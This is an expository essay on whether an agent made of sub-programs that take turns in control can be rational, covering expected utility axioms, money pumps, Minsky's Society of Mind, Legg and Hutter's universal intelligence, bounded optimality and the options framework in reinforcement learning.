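# Intelligence as a set of programs that take turns in control, and what this implies for rationality

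## Shared control and the standard of expected utility

In artificial intelligence and economics, an agent is anything, such as a person, animal, robot or trading program, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. In most theories, each agent has one mind and one set of aims. A different view treats an intelligent agent as a set of interacting programs that take turns deciding what the agent does. For example, someone sets an alarm for six to go running, then switches it off at six and goes back to sleep. The usual explanation is that this person changed their mind or was weak. In the many-programs view, the only thing that changed was which program was in control.

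Does this idea define intelligence, so that to be intelligent is to be such a set of programs, or does it only describe how some intelligent things work? And can such an agent be rational? The usual test of rationality is expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, and an agent made up of many programs seems at first unlikely to pass it.

Control is the power to determine an agent's next action. A sub-program is a part of the agent that can have control by itself for a time, such as the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. A subagent is a sub-program with preferences or a reward of its own. The reflex has no real preferences, so it isn't a subagent, but a craving that ranks cake above fruit and fruit above nothing might count as one. The arbiter is the rule or program that determines which sub-program has control or how to combine subagents' preferences,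 and it can be as simple as a timer.

### Four ways to share control

A delivery robot might have two subagents, one responsible for delivering parcels and the other for keeping the battery charged. The robot can deliver everything now, recharge now, or drop off one parcel on the way to the charger. The parcel subagent scores these plans 10, 0 and 6, and the battery subagent scores them 0, 10 and 7.

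If the subagents take turns, the arbiter is a schedule or a trigger, such as "below 20 percent charge, the battery subagent decides". The subagent in control gets its full 10 and the other gets nothing, so the robot switches between extremes.

The arbiter might instead weight each subagent's scores, add them up, and choose the plan with the highest total. With weights of one half each, the totals are 5, 5 and 6.5, so the robot takes the compromise that neither subagent would have picked alone. If the weights change to 0.8 for parcels and 0.2 for the battery, the totals become 8, 2 and 6.2, and the robot delivers everything.

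Under a unanimity rule, the robot changes its current plan only if no subagent objects. If it is already heading for the charger, the battery subagent blocks both alternatives. If it is already out delivering, the parcel subagent blocks them. The robot's behavior therefore depends on which plan it was already following, even though the subagents and their scores are the same in both cases.

Finally, the subagents might buy control. Each bids for the next action from its own budget, and the highest bidder acts. This arbiter only compares bids, so it needs no information about parcels or batteries, but a subagent that has spent its money cannot bid again until it earns more.

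### What the axioms demand

Expected utility theory concerns choices between prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A prospect's expected utility is found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. For example, a prospect with a one-in-four chance of a utility of 8, and otherwise a utility of 0, has an expected utility of 2. An expected-utility maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

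That leaves open where the numbers come from. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences between prospects and showed that if those preferences obey a few axioms, suitable numbers must exist. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates each of the four axioms with somebody who breaks it:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Somebody who can't compare an apple with an orange, and isn't indifferent either, breaks it.
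- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y in the agent's eyes, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but likes three better than one, breaks it.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third prospect into two options doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. Somebody who takes a sure $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million, breaks it.
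- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Somebody who likes two candy bars better than one, but would accept no risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the second, breaks it.

Being unable to compare an apple and an orange is different from being indifferent between them, and a small improvement to one option reveals the difference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, adding a penny to one makes the agent prefer it. If the penny makes no difference, the agent has incomplete preferences, meaning it doesn't rank the two options, even as equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and some also doubt independence.

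For prospects with finitely many outcomes, the theorem says that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that, for all prospects X and Y,

X is at least as preferred as Y if and only if Σ p_X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) · u(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o, and p_X(o) is the probability of o in prospect X. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius scale. This matters as soon as there are two subagents. Nothing in the theorem gives them a common unit, so "equal weights" means nothing until somebody has decided how much one subagent's 10 counts against the other's. For the delivery robot, the example simply stipulated it.

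The theorem also doesn't describe what goes on inside the agent. It starts from a pattern of preferences, in practice a pattern of choices, and concludes that a utility function can represent it. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* says that decision theory does not presuppose that rational agents have precise numerical beliefs and desires, so the agent need not store any such numbers. Whether it is a single program or a thousand conflicting sub-programs, an agent passes the test if its overall choices fit the required pattern and fails if they don't.

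An agent can also have inconsistent preferences when each of its parts has consistent ones. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, describes a common assumption that the theory of individual choice has far fewer problems than the theory of group choice. But if an individual is itself a group, individual choice can have the same problems. Suppose three subagents decide by majority vote, and each has a transitive ranking of the options: A, B, C for the first, B, C, A for the second, and C, A, B for the third. A majority of two to one prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the agent as a whole has circular preferences. Condorcet described this pattern in 1785. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* raises the same concern about the mind in general, that if it is a collection of subagents with different goals, many ways of combining their preferences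 yield no consistent ordering.

### Why obey the axioms?

The theorem only separates the patterns of preference that a utility function can represent from those it can't, and gives no reason to want to be in either group. *There are no coherence theorems* makes this point against people who cite such results as proof that any agent without a utility function must be losing something it could have kept. Dutch book arguments do involve exploitation, through bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

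The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable when offered but together leave the agent with a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example. Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay a dollar to swap any of them for one he prefers. Starting with C and $100, he pays to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. He now has C and $97, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

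Alex followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available plan was at least as good in every respect and better in some. If he had turned down every offer, he would have had the same computer and three more dollars.

An obvious way for Alex to avoid the money pump is to look ahead. Suppose he knows that exactly three offers are coming and sees that he would accept the last one. Accepting the middle offer would then leave him with C, while refusing it would leave him with B, which he prefers, so he would refuse it. Knowing this, he accepts the first offer, pays one dollar to trade his C for a B, and makes no further trades.

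Gustafsson answers by reordering the offers. Alex now owns an A and has the same circular preferences. The dealer first offers to go away for a dollar. If Alex refuses, the dealer will offer to swap A for B and then leave. If he refuses that too, the dealer will offer to swap A for C. Alex reasons backward from the last offer. He would accept C for A, so refusing B means getting C, and he prefers B to C. Refusing to pay the dollar therefore means getting B, and he prefers A less a dollar to B. So he pays at the start, knowing what the later offers would be, although he could have kept his computer for free by refusing all three.

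Concluding from this result that Alex's preferences are irrational requires several premises, none of which is in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Alex must prefer each computer by enough to pay something for it. He must know the whole series of offers in advance, since losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. What is rational for him at each point must depend only on the options still open, not on what he gave up or planned earlier. Otherwise he could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and stick to it. Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free must be irrational. And preferences that lead to trouble in one possible situation must be irrational in every situation, even for an agent who never meets such a dealer. Gustafsson defends all of these premises at length, but for continuity he still gets only what he describes as almost a money-pump argument.

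Another premise, stated mostly in a footnote, is that the preferences must stay the same throughout the series. For an agent made up of many programs, it is the most important premise.

### Two sub-programs and twenty coins

Suppose an agent has 20 coins and can be in state A or state B. Sub-program X prefers A and sub-program Y prefers B. They take turns in control, starting with X, and whichever is in control can pay one coin to switch the state. The agent starts in B. X pays a coin to switch to A, then Y pays a coin to switch back to B. After ten turns, the agent is back in B with 10 coins.

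Was each of those payments sensible for the sub-program that made it? That depends on what a turn in the favored state is worth. Say it is worth 3 coins to each of them, and that both also care about the common purse. When X switches, it gets one turn in A, worth 3. This costs the coin X pays and the coin Y will pay to undo the switch, so X comes out 1 ahead. The same sum holds for Y, and on the last turn, with nobody left to undo the switch, the gain is 2. Each of them therefore pays every time, even with perfect foresight. (If a turn were worth only a coin and a half, a far-sighted X would leave the state alone and the purse would stay at 20. Short-sighted sub-programs would go on paying.)

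For comparison, the agent could have stayed in B for all ten turns, or it could have switched to A on turn 1, stayed there for five turns, then switched to B on turn 6 and stayed there.

| Plan | Turns in A | Turns in B | Coins left | Worth to X | Worth to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Switch every turn | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Switch twice | 5 | 5 | 18 | 33 | 33 |

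Staying in B is no improvement for X, so the 10 lost coins alone don't prove that anything went wrong. But switching only twice would leave both X and Y better off than constant switching, because each would get the same number of turns in its favored state for two coins instead of ten. They can't reach this outcome by alternating control. The plan requires Y to stay in A on turns 2 and 4 in exchange for X staying in B on turns 7 and 9. By turn 7, X has already had its five turns in A and gains by switching back. Y can predict this, so it has no reason to wait.

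Whether this agent is rational depends on whether we judge its sub-programs, the whole agent at a single moment, or the whole agent over time. X and Y are each rational, since each has complete and transitive preferences and takes the option it prefers whenever it has control. The whole agent is also rational at any single moment, because under turn-taking it has the preferences of whichever sub-program is in charge. On turn 4, for example, it can pay or stay put, and it does what Y prefers. (Agents with other arbiters can fail even at a single moment, as the three voters show, because the voters' joint preferences are circular at any given time.) Over all ten turns, however, the agent looks irrational, because its ten moves add up to a dominated strategy.

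Philosophers disagree about whether that last level counts. Thoma (2024) notes that many decision theorists hold to "time-slice rationality", the view that the requirements of rationality apply only at a moment, not across time. By that standard the agent has done nothing wrong. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, reports that Isaac Levi reached a similar verdict about money pumps. Levi argued that the victim can only predict its later choices, not make them now, so it never chooses an option that is dominated by another one open to it. He compared the loss to a tax. Rabinowicz replies that we can imagine an agent who could settle the whole series in one decision but never does. Such an agent is exploitable only because it decides piecemeal, so Rabinowicz takes money pumps to show that an agent should satisfy the axioms if it is going to decide things one at a time.

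Levi's description is literally true of X and Y, because X cannot make Y's moves. The single decision that Rabinowicz has in mind would have to come from an arbiter that could hold both to a schedule, but this agent's arbiter only passes control back and forth. Still, the time-slice view seems too lenient here. The encyclopedia entry on dynamic choice allows that an agent too fragmented to have lasting concerns may naturally be inconsistent over time, and says the puzzle is about agents that have such concerns but serve them badly. This agent has a lasting concern, since on every turn both of its sub-programs aim to get coins, yet it wastes eight of them.

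The coin example is not a money pump in Gustafsson's sense, although it looks like one. Alex has a single set of preferences that runs in a circle, but nobody in the coin example has circular preferences, since X always prefers A and Y always prefers B. Gustafsson contrasts money pumps with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. That happens only because the players want different things. In his money pumps the agent wants the same things at every step, so one would expect its earlier and later selves to be able to coordinate, and their failure to do so points to a fault in the preferences. X and Y, like the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, want different things, so their loss points to a fault in how they share control.

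One can still assign the whole agent a utility function by counting entire histories as outcomes. A contributor to *A confusion about preference orderings*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person who likes green shirts on weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and every Monday. This person is not a money pump, because they are paying for what they want. Similarly, a function that ranks "A on odd turns, B on even turns" highest fits all ten of the agent's moves. Another contributor objects that if any history can be an outcome, then any behavior counts as rational and the theory rules nothing out. Gustafsson's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only where it could be rational to care about the difference. The coin example suggests a simpler check, which is to look at what each part prefers. X and Y both prefer the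 history with two switches, so the function credits the agent with a taste for alternation that neither of them has.

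## Minsky's Society of Mind and the attempt to define intelligence by its parts

The best-known version of the many-programs view comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he tried to explain how a mind can arise from mindless parts. He calls these parts agents, although in the usual sense only the whole person is an agent and the parts are sub-programs. He calls a group of agents that does a job together an agency.

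Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. A sub-program called Builder is in control, and it switches on three others: Begin, which picks a place for the tower; Add, which puts on another block; and End, which checks whether the tower is high enough. Add switches on Find, Get and Put. These switch on See, Grasp, Move and Release, and so on down to the programs that work single muscles. Someone watching from outside would think that Builder knows how to build towers, but it only switches on other programs and can't stack blocks itself.

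Builder also existed as a computer program. In the late 1960s Minsky and a colleague at MIT, Seymour Papert, worked on a robot that used a mechanical hand and a television camera to build with children's blocks. It took them and their students several years and hundreds of small programs. Even keeping the robot from reusing a block that was already holding up the tower was a problem.

One objection is that explaining a mind by smaller minds explains nothing. If Builder has to be intelligent to do its job, its intelligence still has to be explained. Minsky raises this point early in the book and compares such a theory to a famous nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed as having a person hidden inside. The reply is that the parts can get simpler at every step. The theorist must replace any part that does something complicated with a group of parts that do simpler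 things, and continue until no part needs any intelligence.

Minsky argues that parts can produce a skill together even if none of them has it alone. In his example, no single board can hold a mouse, but six boards nailed into a box can, because each blocks one direction. This seems right as far as it goes, but it explains a skill only as well as someone has broken that skill down into simpler parts. Minsky and Papert largely did this for stacking blocks. A part such as "the wish to get some work done" is much more like the person inside the chess machine, until someone shows what it consists of.

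### How control changes hands

Most children like knocking towers down as well as building them, so Minsky adds a sub-program called Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals for control of Play. Play competes with Eat and Sleep for control of the child. Under Minsky's "principle of noncompromise", a long conflict between two sub-programs, such as Builder and Wrecker, weakens the program above them against its own rivals. If the conflict goes on, a rival takes over.

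Minsky gives no numbers, but invented ones make a change of control easier to follow. Suppose the strongest sub-program at each level has control.

1. At the start, Play has a strength of 10 and Sleep a strength of 4. The child is getting tired, so Sleep gains 1 every minute. Play has control, and the child stacks blocks.
2. At minute 2 the tower has five blocks. Builder is about to add a sixth, and Wrecker is about to knock the tower over. Each blocks the other.
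3. The deadlock weakens Play-with-Blocks. If Play-with-Dolls were strong enough, it would take over now, and the child would drop the blocks and pick up a doll. Suppose it isn't.
4. The weakness spreads upward, and Play starts to lose 2 every minute. At minute 3 it is still ahead of Sleep, by 8 to 7.
5. At minute 4 Sleep is ahead by 8 to 6 and takes control. The child goes to bed.

Without the quarrel, Sleep would not have overtaken Play until minute 7. A sub-program can keep running after it loses control, so Builder can go on stacking blocks in the child's head after bedtime. Once Play stops holding Wrecker back, Wrecker needs only a moment for one last kick. This is one of Minsky's explanations for why children smash things when somebody calls them away from a game.

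In this story, a comparison of strengths settles conflicts at each level. Minsky doubts that every mind needs a topmost center of control, and the mind described here has none.

The principle of noncompromise is crude but often sensible. While Builder and Wrecker block each other, the child gets neither a taller tower nor a crash, and might as well do something else. The arbiter can work this out without knowing anything about blocks. An expected-utility maximizer would compare the value of another minute of play with that of a minute of sleep, whereas the principle relies on how long the conflict has already lasted. That can be a fair guide, since a conflict that has lasted two minutes may well last a third. But the principle can also send the child to bed just before the next block would have settled the conflict.

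Waiting for one more block would have suited both Builder and Wrecker, since Builder could have added to the tower and Wrecker would have had a louder crash. Minsky mentions this bargain and thinks that the larger agencies in a real child might be able to strike it, but that the smallest sub-programs have too little information to negotiate. The loss comes from how Builder and Wrecker share control, as it did with X and Y and their twenty coins.

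Sub-programs can also get around the arbiter. Minsky was once getting sleepy while trying to concentrate on a problem, and then imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. Anger at Challenger kept Minsky working for a while, although the real competitor had never cared about such problems. In Minsky's account, Work used Anger to hold off Sleep, and had to do so through a fantasy because it has no direct connection to either. If Work could switch Sleep off, people would soon wear out their bodies. A person's inability to decide to be alert may therefore be a safeguard rather than a defect, but this is an evolutionary guess, and Minsky offers no evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

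Before Minsky, Selfridge (1959) had programs compete by strength. In *Pandemonium*, he proposed a pattern-recognition system made up of four levels of "demons". In a version that reads letters, data demons would store the image, and computational demons would measure features such as slanted lines. A cognitive demon for each letter would weigh these measurements and compute a "shriek", and a single decision demon would pick the loudest. The competition settles only what the machine is looking at. The winner doesn't go on to run the machine, so the design has an arbiter but little turn-taking. Selfridge chose it partly because a collection of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than a machine in which every part immediately affects every other.

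### Testing the definition

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky uses "intelligence" in its everyday sense, the ability to solve hard problems. He doesn't turn his theory into a definition on which a thing is intelligent if and only if it is a set of interacting programs that take turns in control. When an imaginary critic asks for a more exact definition, he says only that intelligence is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. On that account, it disappears as we learn more, like "the unexplored regions of Africa". Minsky also says that mindless parts add up to intelligence only when they fit together in "certain very special ways", so having parts isn't enough.

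Having programs that take turns in control is clearly not enough to make a system intelligent. Few people would call a thermostat intelligent, but it can have a heating program that has control below 19 degrees and a cooling program that has control above 24. The temperature determines which program has control, and the programs interact because each changes the temperature that the other responds to. The thermostat even comes close to Minsky's account of having a goal. Minsky describes a "difference-engine", a machine that contains a description of a desired situation and parts that respond to differences between that description and the actual situation by reducing them. The thermostat's temperature limits describe the desired situation, and its two programs reduce the differences.

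A defender might call the thermostat very slightly intelligent, but would then have to explain what makes something more intelligent. Having more parts can't be the answer, because a building with forty such thermostats is no cleverer than a building with one. The defender could require that the parts work together well enough to solve hard problems, but that would define intelligence by the ability to solve hard problems rather than by its parts.

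Is having several programs at least necessary? The trouble here is that anyone can turn one program into several on paper. Let f be the rule by which some agent chooses its actions, and divide the situations it can meet into two groups, S₁ and S₂. Let f₁ be the part of the rule that covers S₁ and f₂ the part that covers S₂, and add an arbiter that checks which group the current situation belongs to:

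f(s) = f₁(s) if s is in S₁, and f₂(s) if s is in S₂.

A chess program can be split into two programs, one for positions with queens on the board and one for positions without, and still play exactly the same moves. Splitting again gives four programs, and this can continue until every situation has its own. (A probability distribution can likewise be factored into many different sets of subagents.) Programs can also be merged. A thermostat's separate heating and cooling programs can become one program that heats below 19 degrees and cools above 24. If every agent can be described as either a set of programs or a single program, then defining intelligence as a set of programs that take turns in control excludes no agent.

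*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, distinguishes the agent function, which assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent could have had, from the agent program, which runs on a machine and produces those actions. Many programs can produce the same function, so counting sub-programs makes sense only for the program, and only once somebody has specified what makes two stretches of code separate programs.

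The definition could naturally require the parts to have separate goals, separate memories or separate information. Any of these requirements would block the paper division of the chess program, because its two halves both aim at checkmate and can consult the same record of the game. But each requirement would also exclude agents that are intelligent. If the parts must have separate goals, a person who became wholehearted about everything would stop being intelligent. Now suppose an agent has two sub-programs, neither of which has access to the other's memories or information, and an engineer connects them. The agent can do everything it could do before and probably more, but it no longer counts as intelligent if the parts must have separate memories or information.

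The remaining claim is about how intelligent things happen to work, and it needs evidence. Minsky's evidence came largely from the robot. According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, Minsky and Papert found no single method that could handle even block towers. For example, the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects it was likely to see. This finding applied to the methods of the time. A single large neural network, trained by one procedure, can now recognize objects far better than Minsky's robot did, though such a network may develop parts of its own during training.

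### Definitions that look at results

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the opposite approach and ignored what is inside. They collected informal definitions of human intelligence from experts, looked for what these had in common, and put it into a formula meant to apply to any machine. It measures how well an agent does across all the environments that a computer could simulate:

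Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum running over all such environments μ.

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment of 3 bits counts for 1/8 and one of 10 bits for 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.1 from the pair, while one that scores 0 in the first and 1 in the second gets about 0.001.

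Legg and Hutter use rewards because they didn't want to assume that a machine understands instructions. Similarly, a tester can't explain a task to a rat and has to guide it with food. Legg and Hutter's preference for simplicity has a precedent in human tests. In Raven's progressive matrices, where the test-taker has to continue a sequence of shapes, the right answer is the one that the simplest pattern predicts.

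The thermostat gets a very low score because it does well only in environments that reward holding a temperature. Dividing it into two programs or merging it into one makes no difference, since the formula depends only on what the agent does. The measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, but it is nothing like Minsky's society, because it has a single goal and its hypotheses never take turns in control.

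AIXI also can't exist, because no computer could carry out its calculations. No one can compute K exactly for every environment either, so a tester could only approximate the measure. Russell and Subramanian object to ideals of this kind in general. A perfectly rational agent would take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but working out which action that is takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. A chess program that is certain to find the right move may take 10^50 times too long.

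They therefore apply the standard to programs instead of actions. A machine with limited speed and memory can run only finitely many programs, and at least one of them must do at least as well as all the others. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs such a program. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where **E** is the set of environments the agent might face, with a probability for each, and V is the utility that program l can be expected to achieve when M runs it there.

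Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, goes further and says that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited machine. If an agent can't calculate what it should do, the question of what it should do has no answer. One can only ask how to set up the agent so that it does best on average.

The utility function in the expected-utility formula belongs to whoever judges the agent. The agent needn't have consistent preferences if checking them for consistency would hurt its performance more than the mistakes do. The coin-wasting agent still fails, provided its machine could run an arbiter that holds X and Y to the two-switch schedule, because a judge who cares about X and Y at all will prefer that schedule, whatever weight each gets.

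Bounded optimality has its own weaknesses. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who thinks it is the right goal for designing agents, notes that it depends on which problems one expects the agent to meet, and that there is no obvious criterion for deciding this. Finding the best program is also usually too hard. The first difficulty matters more here because, with enough assumptions, one could probably excuse any behavior. Russell reports that many researchers now explain people's apparent irrationality as the product of a well-designed program on limited hardware, and adds that this works if you make enough assumptions.

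Bounded optimality also fails as a definition of intelligence because it can include a thermostat. If the thermostat's chip is small enough, its heating and cooling programs may well be the best software it can run, which would make it bounded-optimal. It would be reasonable to call this thermostat rational, since it makes the best possible use of very limited hardware, but not to call it intelligent.

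### Why a limited machine may need many parts

Bounded optimality can favor an agent with several sub-programs, though it doesn't require them. Russell and Subramanian study a machine that runs a list of decision procedures one after another. Each procedure takes a certain time and recommends an action of a certain quality. At the deadline, the machine takes the best action recommended so far.

If the machine knows the deadline, it needs only one procedure, the best one that finishes in time. One procedure is also enough if there is no deadline but the answer loses a fixed amount of value every second. When the deadline is uncertain, running two procedures in sequence can be better. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and gives an answer of quality 0.5, a slow one takes 5 seconds and gives an answer of quality 0.9, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next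 10 seconds. The quick procedure alone has a 0.9 probability of finishing in time, for an expected quality of 0.45. The slow one alone has a 0.5 probability of finishing in time, which also gives 0.45. Running the quick one first and then the slow one gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61, because the machine has a rough answer from second 1 and a good one from second 6.

Russell and Subramanian tested the idea on a simulated mail sorter that has to read the zip code on each letter before the next letter arrives. It could choose among 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. On the same hardware, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network when both ran at their best speed, about six letters a minute. In a separate test, the sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became more irregular.

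That is an argument for having more than one program, but not for a society of them. The networks all serve the same purpose, run in a fixed order, and never compete for control.

Minsky gives a different reason, from an early learning machine called the Snarc. It had forty parts with more or less random connections, and after each success a reward made every part more likely to activate the same parts again. The Snarc soon learned to get through easy mazes while avoiding a predator, but it never learned to solve hard problems. In a complicated maze, the same part might suggest a good direction at one moment and a bad one at another. The reward at the end strengthened both suggestions, which tended to cancel out. Minsky concluded that a machine of limited size has to reuse its parts in different ways in different contexts to solve complicated problems. It must then keep track of which context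 it is in, and a hierarchy of sub-programs that switch each other on and off is one way to do that. A machine with unlimited room could avoid the problem by keeping a separate part for every context.

### Doyle's self-governing agents

In his book, Minsky says a good deal about conflict and little about rationality. In *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government*, Doyle (1987) tried to combine Minsky's ideas with decision theory. Doyle starts from the idea that people choose more than their actions. For example, they settle an argument by picking the explanation they like best, or read reviews to find out whether they ought to like a film. In "rational self-government", an agent applies expected utility to its own mind. At each instant, it considers how it would like to change its beliefs, preferences, plans or ways of reasoning, and makes the change with the best expected consequences.

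No real agent has time for that, so Doyle adds a constitution, a set of "laws of thought" that restrict which states of mind the agent can be in. Whatever these laws guarantee holds without deliberation. The constitution thus sets a minimum level of rationality, and the time available limits how far the agent can rise above it. The agent can also choose some of these laws, much as a person might adopt the habit of never shopping while hungry.

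Doyle's notion of representational self-government is the idea closest to a society of sub-programs. Doyle describes a state of mind as a set of attitudes, including beliefs, desires and intentions, which may come from different sources and conflict. Suppose someone prefers cake to fruit because of taste, but also prefers fruit to cake because of their doctor's advice. No utility function fits both preferences. Until one of them changes, Doyle says, the person can act rationally only with respect to some subset of their attitudes. The action represents the attitudes they choose to act on, roughly as a member of parliament represents some of the voters. Eating either food can therefore be rational, depending on which preference the person acts on.

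Doyle allows the choice of which attitudes get represented to be either rational or constitutional. A rational choice needs further preferences about which attitudes to act on, and those could conflict too. A constitutional rule, such as "on weekdays, follow the doctor", settles the choice without further deliberation, and so serves as the arbiter.

Over a month of desserts, such an agent can end up with a dominated plan, as the agent with the coins did. Doyle's framework allows for this more explicitly than most, because any belief, desire or intention in it can change from one moment to the next, while philosophers and economists usually treat beliefs and preferences as fixed or slow to change. Money-pump arguments assume fixed preferences, so they don't apply to an agent whose constitution keeps putting different preferences in control. To argue that such an agent should be consistent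 over time, one would have to argue that it should have a better constitution.

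## A learning agent whose sub-programs serve one reward

Doyle's agent can act on one preference today and on a conflicting one tomorrow. It is easier to judge whether an agent is rational when its sub-programs have no conflicting preferences. The clearest case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) described an agent whose sub-programs, which they called options, take turns in control and all serve one reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), options are still the most widely used formalism for actions that extend over time.

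At each step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action, which leads to a new state and a numerical reward. For a robot in a maze, the state might be the square it stands on, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a state worth 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if two steps away.

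An option has three parts:

- Where it may start: the set of states in which the arbiter can choose it.
- What it does: a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state the option covers.
- When it stops: a probability of stopping in each state.

For example, an option for docking with a battery charger might start only when the charger is in sight, steer the robot toward it, and stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of it. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step, so the arbiter can compare "move one square left" directly with "go and recharge".

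In the basic version, the arbiter chooses an option, which has control until it stops, and then the arbiter chooses again. The agent may therefore act differently in the same state, depending on which option has control. Sutton and his coauthors point out that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different actions at the same point in between.

### What an option is worth

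To choose well, the arbiter needs a value for each option in each state. For an arbiter that always picks the best option available, the values satisfy

Q(s, o) = E[ r + γ^k · max Q(s′, o′) ], with the maximum over all options o′ that can start in s′.

Q(s, o) is the value of giving option o control in state s. The option keeps control for k steps and stops in state s′, and r is the reward the agent collects during those steps, discounted back to the start. The discount γ, here 0.9, applies once for each of the k steps, so slow options are discounted more than quick ones. The maximum is the value of the best option that can take over in s′. E is the expected value, since chance may affect the reward, the duration and the final state.

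Q appears on both sides because the value of an option depends on what can follow it. The agent can still solve the equation by starting with arbitrary guesses, putting them into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeating. Sutton and colleagues note that this converges on the correct values if the agent can predict where each option leads and how much reward it earns.

Suppose two options can start in the robot's current state, and neither earns any reward on the way. The first takes three steps and ends in a state worth 10, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The second takes one step and ends in a state worth 6, so its value is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The first option gets control because its value is higher.

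This agent is an expected-utility maximizer. Its outcomes are entire histories, and the utility of a history is the discounted sum of its rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that one can also go from utilities to rewards. If an agent's preferences between gambles over histories obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, one can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. (For a reward that depends only on the latest step, the preferences must obey one more axiom.)

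Because the designer fixes the reward before the agent acts, the robot makes a mistake if it gives control to the option worth 5.4. Nobody can justify that choice by inventing a preference for short trips, as they could with the utility functions over entire histories discussed earlier.

### Interrupting an option

A weakness of the basic arrangement is that the agent can't switch to another option while one is running. Suppose that after one step of the first option, the robot reaches a state in which a third option can start. The third option takes one step and ends in a state worth 9.5, so its value is 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. The first option still needs two steps to reach its 10, so continuing is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If the arbiter interrupts the first option and gives control to the third, the value at the start rises from 7.29 to 0.9 × 8.55, or about 7.70.

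Sutton and his coauthors proved that this holds in general. Take any set of options and any fixed rule by which the arbiter chooses among them. Now let the arbiter also interrupt an option whenever continuing is worth less than choosing afresh by the same rule. Then:

1. The new arrangement is worth at least as much as the old one in every state.
2. It is worth strictly more in every state from which there is some chance of an interruption.

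The proof works the same way as the example. Interrupting once replaces a lower value (8.1) with a higher one (8.55) and leaves everything before it unchanged, so the value at the start can't fall. The same argument applies to each later interruption.

One of their demonstrations is a navigation task with seven landmarks, each with an option that takes the agent straight to it from anywhere within a certain distance. When the agent ran every option to its end, its best route from start to goal took 600 steps. When it could interrupt options, it cut corners and needed 474. The best possible route took 425, so interrupting eliminated most of the 175 extra steps. This took little extra computation, because the agent had already worked out the values it needed to decide when to interrupt.

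Switching helps this agent, though it ruined the one with the twenty coins, because this agent's sub-programs share one reward. When Y took over from X and paid to switch the state, Y gained and X lost. The interruption theorem requires that the same reward measure both the option that loses control and the one that gains it. If X's and Y's scores were added into one reward, never switching would be worth 70, switching twice 66, and switching every turn 50. An arbiter that maximized this sum would leave the agent in B and keep all twenty coins. If such an agent had correct values and could refuse trades, a dealer also couldn't lead it through a series of trades that left it where it started but poorer, because that would lower the total it maximizes.

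An agent made of programs that take turns in control can therefore still satisfy expected utility theory, as long as its arbiter values every option by the same reward.

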